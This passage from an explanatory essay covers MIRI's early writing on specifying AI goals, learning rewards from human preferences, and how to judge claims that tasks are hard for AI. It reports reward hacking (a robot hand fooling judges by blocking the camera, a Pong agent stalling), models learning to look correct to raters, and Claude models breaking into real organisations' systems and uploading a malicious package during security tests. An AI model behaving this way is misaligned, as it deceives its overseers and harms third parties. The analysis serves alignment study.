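Both sides cite what MIRI's writers said before language models could do these things. The passages below come from Yudkowsky's essay and from texts that Barnett quotes, including a 2013 essay by Bensinger and MIRI's 2017 technical agenda.

| Text | What it says | The difficulty it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2007) | Each condition added to a wish leaves another loophole | Specifying values |
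| Yudkowsky (2007) | A safe genie must share all of its user's criteria for judging outcomes | Making the system pursue them |
| Bensinger (2013) | Programmers must write the goal before the machine can understand what they mean | Both |
| Soares (2016) | Extracting preferences safely from a model of a human is hard | Specifying values |
| MIRI's agenda (2017) | Working out the intended goals is not enough to make a system pursue them | Making the system pursue them |
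| Soares (2017) | Designers need a good way for the AI to learn values, and must connect its choices to the result | Both |

None of these passages predicts that a very capable machine would fail to understand people, so the simplest version of the charge is wrong. Barnett is right, though, that several of them treat specifying values as a serious difficulty in itself. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict. The ending, about a genie that shares your values, supports his reading. But most of the essay describes a badly specified goal, and readers could reasonably conclude that specifying the goal was a large part of the problem.

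The texts also contain an assumption about timing. Bensinger argued that a superintelligence would understand its makers' values too late, because the makers would already have written its goal into an earlier version that did not understand those values. But language models understood instructions long before anyone had built a superintelligence. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability.

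As evidence of Yudkowsky's view at the time, one of Barnett's commenters cited an old forum remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark is close to calling language AI-complete, and it was a poor guide to the order in which abilities would arrive.

But MIRI distinguished what is hard to write down from what is hard to learn. In its 2017 agenda, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It also noted that a program can learn to identify cats in pictures, though nobody can realistically write a rule for doing so, and suggested that machines could learn values from data in a similar way. In the four-premise argument about knowledge that Lenat's work tested, MIRI would have accepted the premise that people cannot write the knowledge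 down, but not the premise that a machine has no other way to get it.

The agenda cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the further claim that understanding a goal is not enough. The agenda's own example is that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

A small experiment makes the difference between knowing a goal and pursuing it easier to see. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but defining one for a machine is harder. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a definition that took its researchers two hours to write:

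reward = roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × slide).

Here roll is how fast the robot rotates backwards, height is the height of its body, effort combines the commands to its motors with the speed of its joints, and slide is how fast it moves backwards. A robot trained to maximise this reward learned to flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip learned from people's judgements. Learning from judgements took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The assessment is informal, because the researchers gave neither flip a score and supplied the judgements themselves.

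The learned reward replaces the written formula through a repeated cycle:

1. The robot moves, at first at random.
2. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to score the robot's movements so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. A second network, which controls the robot, learns by trial and error to get high scores from the predictor.

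If two clips have total scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predictor's probability that the person will prefer the first is

e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses the first clip, and about 1.31 if they choose the second, in which case training changes the scores more. A language model learns from the next word in the same way, except that here a person supplies the right answer.

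The predictor could only tell good backflips from bad ones. The second network moves the robot's leg, and it is trained to make movements that the predictor scores highly. This supports part of Barnett's case, since people conveyed a goal they found hard to write down, although a backflip is a far simpler goal than human morality. It also took little human effort. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the tasks' own written rewards.

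### Learning to please the judge

The experiment also supports MIRI's side, because training rewards the controlling network for a high score from a predictor, not directly for doing a backflip. The predictor has learned what a person approved of in short clips, so when approval differs from success, training reinforces whatever earns approval.

OpenAI saw this happen when it trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object instead, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. Suppose a real attempt to grasp looks successful to that person 60% of the time, and hovering in front of the camera looks successful 95% of the time. Even if the training procedure works as intended, the predictor will learn to score hovering higher, and the hand will learn to hover. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that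 helped people judge depth, but they could do so only because somebody had noticed it.

A predictor can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. New comparisons during training usually prevented this. Yudkowsky's device has a similar weakness, because it avoids outcomes in which the user presses its regret button, and so a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

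Developers use the same basic method when they train language models on people's choices between two answers. A model may learn to give correct answers or answers that look correct to the person choosing, and both get the same ratings whenever that person cannot tell the difference. Learned graders for other tasks share this weakness.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

More recent evidence comes from tests of how well AI can break into computers. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but Paganini's *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (2026) reports that an outside partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

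In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it could not reach the fictional target, it found and broke into the real site. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software, treating this as part of the simulation.

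In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

These incidents are an imperfect example of a system that knows what people want and does something else. The models' instructions described a simulation, so part of their mistake was factual. An actor who breaks into the wrong house because the director said it was the film set may still disapprove of burglary, but he is harder to excuse if he sees family photographs on the wall and carries on. Claude can readily explain why nobody should break into a stranger's website, but knowing this did not make it stop and check when there were signs that the target was real.

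The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, though the search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. These numbers do not give a reliable failure rate, because in many of the tests the models may never have been able to reach a real target. The numbers are still compatible with Barnett's observation that language models usually do what people intend.

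In a review of his post a year later, Barnett put more weight on this behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 people concerned with AI safety commonly expected a general AI to pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that language models typically don't do this. That is a fair criticism of the old examples. Developers have made progress on getting models to act on people's wishes as well as understand them, but the models' actions are less dependable than their understanding, as the break-ins illustrate. Good behaviour today is also limited evidence of how a system much more capable than its judges would behave, because such a system could earn the same ratings by deceiving them.

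People also disagree about how closely an AI's motives must match human values. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* implies that a safe machine must share all of human morality. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to go rogue. If that is right, the complexity of human values matters less than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Developers could aim for something simpler, such as a firm refusal to break into real computers, but they would still have to make it hold in situations that training did not cover.

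## How to judge claims today that a task is hard for AI

Experts still call many tasks hard for AI, but few now mention the labour of writing rules. They usually point to a problem with learning, such as a shortage of examples, or with checking, such as the lack of a quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. These are better reasons than many of the old ones, but people can still repeat the old mistake by assuming that a machine cannot learn to judge an answer because nobody can write down what makes the answer good.

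### The AI Security Institute's list

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked experts what still stops machines from automating most cognitive work, and summarised their answers in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. The summary is undated but probably comes from the second half of 2025 or early 2026, because it mentions a vending-machine experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 and a rate of progress that was out of date by late 2026. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough, so the summary gives little space to people like LeCun who think AI needs a different approach.

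The summary covers six of the eight limitations that AISI identified:

| Why the task is hard | What the reason concerns | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success is hard to verify | Checking | Some progress on tasks that people have to judge |
| It takes people a long time | Learning, and checking when results come late | Rapid progress in software |
| The setting is messy | Learning, because few examples resemble it | Large gains, but much weaker than on tidy tests |
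| AI makes occasional confident errors | Learning and checking | Few errors on easy questions, but some persist |
| The worker has to learn on the job | Learning after training has ended | Little direct evidence |
| It needs original insight | Learning and checking | Major results in mathematics, less elsewhere |

The judgement about long tasks went out of date fastest. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and AISI extended the trend to predict that models would complete month-long software tasks by 2030. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the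 longest horizon at 27 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings longer, so a model would reach it around September 2027 at the newer rate, or in mid-2028 at the old one. These dates assume that the doubling continues, and they apply mainly to software tasks with checkable answers.

### Messy work, errors and new ideas

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude ran a vending machine as a small business and failed to make a profit. Better evidence about messy work now comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish employees' research tasks without help. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from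 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The differences between types of task are harder to explain. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a stumble in core software engineering. But a programmer can test such code by running it, so the lack of a check probably doesn't explain the low score.

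*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that standard tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. One projection from test scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from the projection. In 2025, METR's horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, METR's 27 hours at 50% would correspond to a little over five hours at 80%, or about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But these corrections would have to be very large to remove the gap.

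The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AI still falls short on most of the projects, but anyone who called such work hard in 2025 and expected it to stay as hard for another year would have been badly wrong.

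AISI's experts were also concerned about confident errors, which depend partly on how developers grade answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, guessing averages 0.2 points, so training encourages it. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model does better by admitting ignorance. AISI notes that some false statements may come from training that rewards confidence rather than from a limit on what the model can do.

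Learning on the job is harder to assess. Models can use a lot of information in a prompt, as the Kalamang translations showed, but a new employee also develops lasting skills through experience. Some of AISI's experts thought that AI could not automate most mental work without the ability to learn in this lasting way. AISI suggests tracking progress by watching whether methods that let a model adjust its own weights spread from laboratory demonstrations to ordinary use.

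Most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. That judgement is now out of date in mathematics, where AI systems have settled many open research questions. Williams reports that independent mathematicians have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. It is still unclear whether the same will happen in fields where testing an idea takes years.

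### Karpathy and Wei on verifiability

People now most often call a task hard for AI because nobody can easily check the result. Andrej Karpathy, who doubted in 2012 that machines would soon understand the photograph of Obama, gave this idea its best-known form in *Verifiability* (2025). He writes that in the 1980s, the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over was whether someone could specify the steps, as in typing or bookkeeping. For systems that learn, he thinks the best predictor is whether a computer can verify the result. The older predictor is close to hand-coding difficulty, while the new one concerns the training signal, which is one part of learning difficulty.

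Karpathy says a machine can practise a verifiable task. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he lists three conditions: the machine can start again after each attempt, it can make many attempts, and something can reward the good ones. He expects progress on other tasks to depend on imitation, or on skills carrying over from tasks that a machine can practise.

The AI researcher Jason Wei had made a similar argument in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take a long time to solve, but a finished grid takes a moment to check. Checking every fact in an essay, however, can take longer than writing it. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to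 verify.

Wei's definition of "easy to verify" is demanding. As the Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026) explains in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, it has five parts:

1. People agree on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes only seconds.
3. A computer can check many answers at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers, and not just pass or fail them.

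Checks help so much because they let a model learn from its own attempts, without being shown how to solve the problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program finds that four are correct. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. One common training method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. In a review that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations.

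But if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens 19% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success (0.9^16), and 85% of the time when the chance is 1% (0.99^16). A task can therefore be easy to verify but too hard to learn through practice, because the model has to succeed occasionally to learn from the checks.

AI progress since 2024 broadly fits the criterion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out, based on measures mostly from programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

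### When nobody can write a grader

People often call a task unverifiable because no one can hand-code a program that grades it. A machine may still be able to learn the task, or learn to grade it.

AI can learn some skills without a grader, from the many good examples people have left. Language models learned to translate mainly by predicting text, without a program that marked their translations. After training on award-winning authors' books, ChatGPT could imitate them well enough to win over expert readers. The criterion is most useful for skills that go beyond the available examples, where a learner has to find out for itself what works.

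Machines can also learn to grade, as the reward predictor did with backflips. Alternatively, people can write what a good answer should contain, and a language model can check whether an answer does. For *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 medical conversations. A language model applying these criteria agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. No programmer could have written rules to recognise every sentence that advises a patient to seek emergency care, for example.

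A learned grader doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose each of nine graders picks the better of two legal arguments 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right 90% of the time. But if all nine pick the argument with the more confident tone over the sound one, adding more graders with the same bias won't help, and training a model on their verdicts would teach it to sound confident.

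Grading also becomes harder once a model is trained to score well with the grader. A grader that judges ordinary answers well may misjudge answers that exploit its weaknesses, just as the robot hand hovering in front of a camera fooled the people watching it. For a task with a learned grader, whether the grader stays accurate as the model improves matters more than its average accuracy.

People can also make a task more verifiable. Wei's example is competition mathematics, which becomes easy to check once someone has prepared the answers. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, points out that parts of a problem may be checkable even when the whole is not, and that an AI agent could create such checks as it works. For example, a program cannot easily grade a market strategy, but it can check the strategy's arithmetic and compare last year's sales forecasts with actual sales.

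The criterion also leaves out what developers choose to work on. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy later gave the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributed the improvement to what OpenAI had put into the training data. Chess was equally verifiable for both models. Karpathy thinks that AI can eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly affects the order in which it does so.

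Few people have tested the criterion systematically. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of AI agents attempting METR's tasks to test several explanations for why the agents are much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which it attributes mostly to its method and data. The result therefore does not refute Karpathy and Wei, but their criterion is still more a plausible rule of thumb than a measured law.

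### Tasks that people have to judge

METR's update in November 2026 included tasks without an automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

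However, METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough for its staff to want to use it.

Steady progress on such tasks can look like no progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains that a researcher who wants a usable idea may reject the output of one model after another, although each comes closer to being usable. Suppose a user needs work worth 70 points out of 100, and four successive models produce work worth 30, 42, 54 and 66. The user finds none of it useful, and then the next model, at 78, seems to acquire the skill suddenly. Someone who recorded only whether the work was useful would have had no warning, so it is better to have judges rate the quality of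 each attempt.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that have no automatic check to remain difficult to establish. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and judges may change their standards as they get used to better work. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI has progressed faster on tasks with an automatic check, but not the stronger claim that it makes no progress on tasks without one.

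### Open-ended fields and household robots

Arvind Narayanan makes a good case for caution about open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that people wrongly generalise from chess, where the rules are complete and a program can play millions of games and learn at once who won. An AI can also write millions of legal arguments, but it has no immediate and accurate way to find out which are good. In medicine, AI may be limited by existing knowledge, since reasoning cannot replace the results of a trial that nobody has run.

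These reasons are about feedback and evidence, so they don't confuse what is hard to program by hand with what is hard to learn. They give more reason to doubt that AI will soon far surpass people in law or medicine than to doubt that it will match them. Human lawyers also learn from slow and noisy feedback, and a machine can learn a great deal from what they have written.

The reasons for caution about robots are different. Most people can see whether a shirt is folded, so checking is not the main problem. But people have not recorded the movements and forces needed to fold one on anything like the scale that they have written text. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Reading the text that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would take a person about 750 million hours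 at 250 words a minute, which is nearly 3,000 times as long.

An hour of movement is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and robot developers can start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures what a sink is and where dirty plates go. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a model that controlled a wheeled robot as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from wheeled robots doing household tasks, and the rest came from other robots and the web. The robot still made mistakes, but the demonstration weakens the argument that robots would need as much movement data as language models needed text.

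Narayanan is sceptical about machines surpassing people at open-ended reasoning, but he also warns against "false comfort" about robots. He thinks a breakthrough could come at any time, as it did in computer vision. A shortage of data is a good reason to expect slow progress only while it lasts, and companies are spending heavily to end it.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

People who follow AI closely still draw very different conclusions from the same progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

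Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel's and Erdil's dates are for slightly different events, because AI could match the best experts without automating all work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that different definitions explain part of such disagreements. It adds that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often disagree even when they use the same definition.

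Success in mathematics may not carry over to every other field, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. AI research is partly similar, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth a month of computing time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an AI "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence for Patel's forecast about AI research than for the one about every field.

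### Six questions to ask

A judgement that a task is hard for AI is easier to assess after asking six questions:

1. What exactly counts as doing the task, and how often does the machine have to succeed?
2. Does the skill leave traces that a machine could learn from, such as text, recordings or records of decisions?
3. Can anyone or anything grade an attempt, how quickly, and would the grader remain accurate if a model trained to please it?
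4. What do the recent trend and a simple baseline predict?
5. What result, by what date, would show that the judgement was wrong?
6. Is the opposite error, expecting success too soon, at least as likely?

The fourth question helps readers avoid relying only on a list of what the task involves, since even a crude trend often beat the experts' judgement. The fifth separates a prediction from an opinion about what AI really understands.

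### A claim about legal strategy

Suppose someone claims that before 2031 no AI will advise clients on whether to settle a lawsuit as well as an experienced lawyer does. "As well" could mean that clients are happier, that they end up with more money or that senior lawyers approve of the advice. A machine might achieve one of these without the others. The human standard may also be lower than it sounds. In a 2010 study by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 481 American lawyers each stated a minimum goal for a case due to go to trial, and 44% of the cases fell short of that goal.

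The skill leaves many traces, because courts publish judgments and large firms keep files on thousands of cases. But many settlements are confidential, and files rarely record everything a lawyer noticed about a client or a judge. A general language model would have learned little about these private details, even though it had learned plenty about law. A firm could supply them, so lack of access to the details is as much of an obstacle as the difficulty of learning the skill.

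Grading is the harder problem. If a client settles for $200,000, nobody finds out what a jury would have awarded. An AI's advice on that case may have been better or worse than the lawyer's, and the outcome does not reveal which. Part of the task is checkable, however. For cases that do go to trial, the AI can give a probability of winning beforehand, and the verdict then gives a Brier score. If claimants win 40% of such trials, a forecaster who says 40% every time will score 0.24:

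0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24.

An AI that cannot beat this baseline is no more useful than knowing the average. One that beats both the baseline and the lawyers has mastered an important part of the job. The trend in freelance work suggests that AI can improve very quickly at tasks judged by people, but it is not direct evidence about legal strategy.

A fair test might give an AI and a group of experienced lawyers the same files from 300 cases as they stood before trial. The claim would be wrong if, by the end of 2030, the AI's forecasts had a clearly lower Brier score than the lawyers' and senior lawyers who did not know who had written the advice preferred the AI's at least half the time. The test would cover only cases that went to trial, which may differ from those that settled. People can also overestimate a model because it writes fluent legal prose and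 passes law exams, when it may be unable to tell that the other side is bluffing.

Given these answers, the claim is too strong. The lack of an automatic check is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon be far better than lawyers at such decisions, and to expect that proving it would take a long time even if it were. But lawyers also learned without such a check, so its absence is only weak evidence that AI can't match them.

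### A claim about household robots

Suppose someone claims that before 2031 no robot will be able to clean up after dinner in a home it has never seen, without human help. How hard this is depends greatly on the reliability required. If the job takes 200 separate actions and the robot performs each one correctly 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 13% of the time (0.99^200). To do so 95% of the time, it could fail at only about one action in 3,900. A robot that can recover from some mistakes, such as by picking up a fork it has dropped, can fail far more often, because only the mistakes it cannot repair, such as a broken glass, spoil the result.

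Records of kitchen cleaning are scarce but growing in number. A person or a trained model can judge from pictures whether the kitchen is clean. But practice is slow, because someone has to dirty the dishes again after the robot washes them, and the robot can practise only as fast as its arms move. In Karpathy's terms, the task is rewardable, but it is hard to reset and inefficient to practise. Simulated kitchens help, although water, cloth and soft food are hard to simulate accurately.

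Optimistic forecasts have been wrong before. Researchers surveyed in 2016, for example, expected laundry-folding robots too soon. Demonstrations can also mislead, because a company can show only the best of many attempts or have a person control the robot remotely.

The claim would be wrong if, by the end of 2030, one model of robot cleaned up successfully in 45 of 50 ordinary homes chosen by an independent tester, with nobody controlling it and without breaking more than a careful person would. Someone who makes the claim should also say what earlier result would change their mind, such as a robot that kept improving in unfamiliar homes as its developers added data and succeeded in half of them by 2028.

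This claim has better support than the one about lawyers, because data is measurably scarce, practice is slow, and past forecasts have been too optimistic. A reasonable estimate of the chance of such a robot by the end of 2030 is therefore below one half, but not close to zero, since new data or better use of existing data could end the shortage within a few years.
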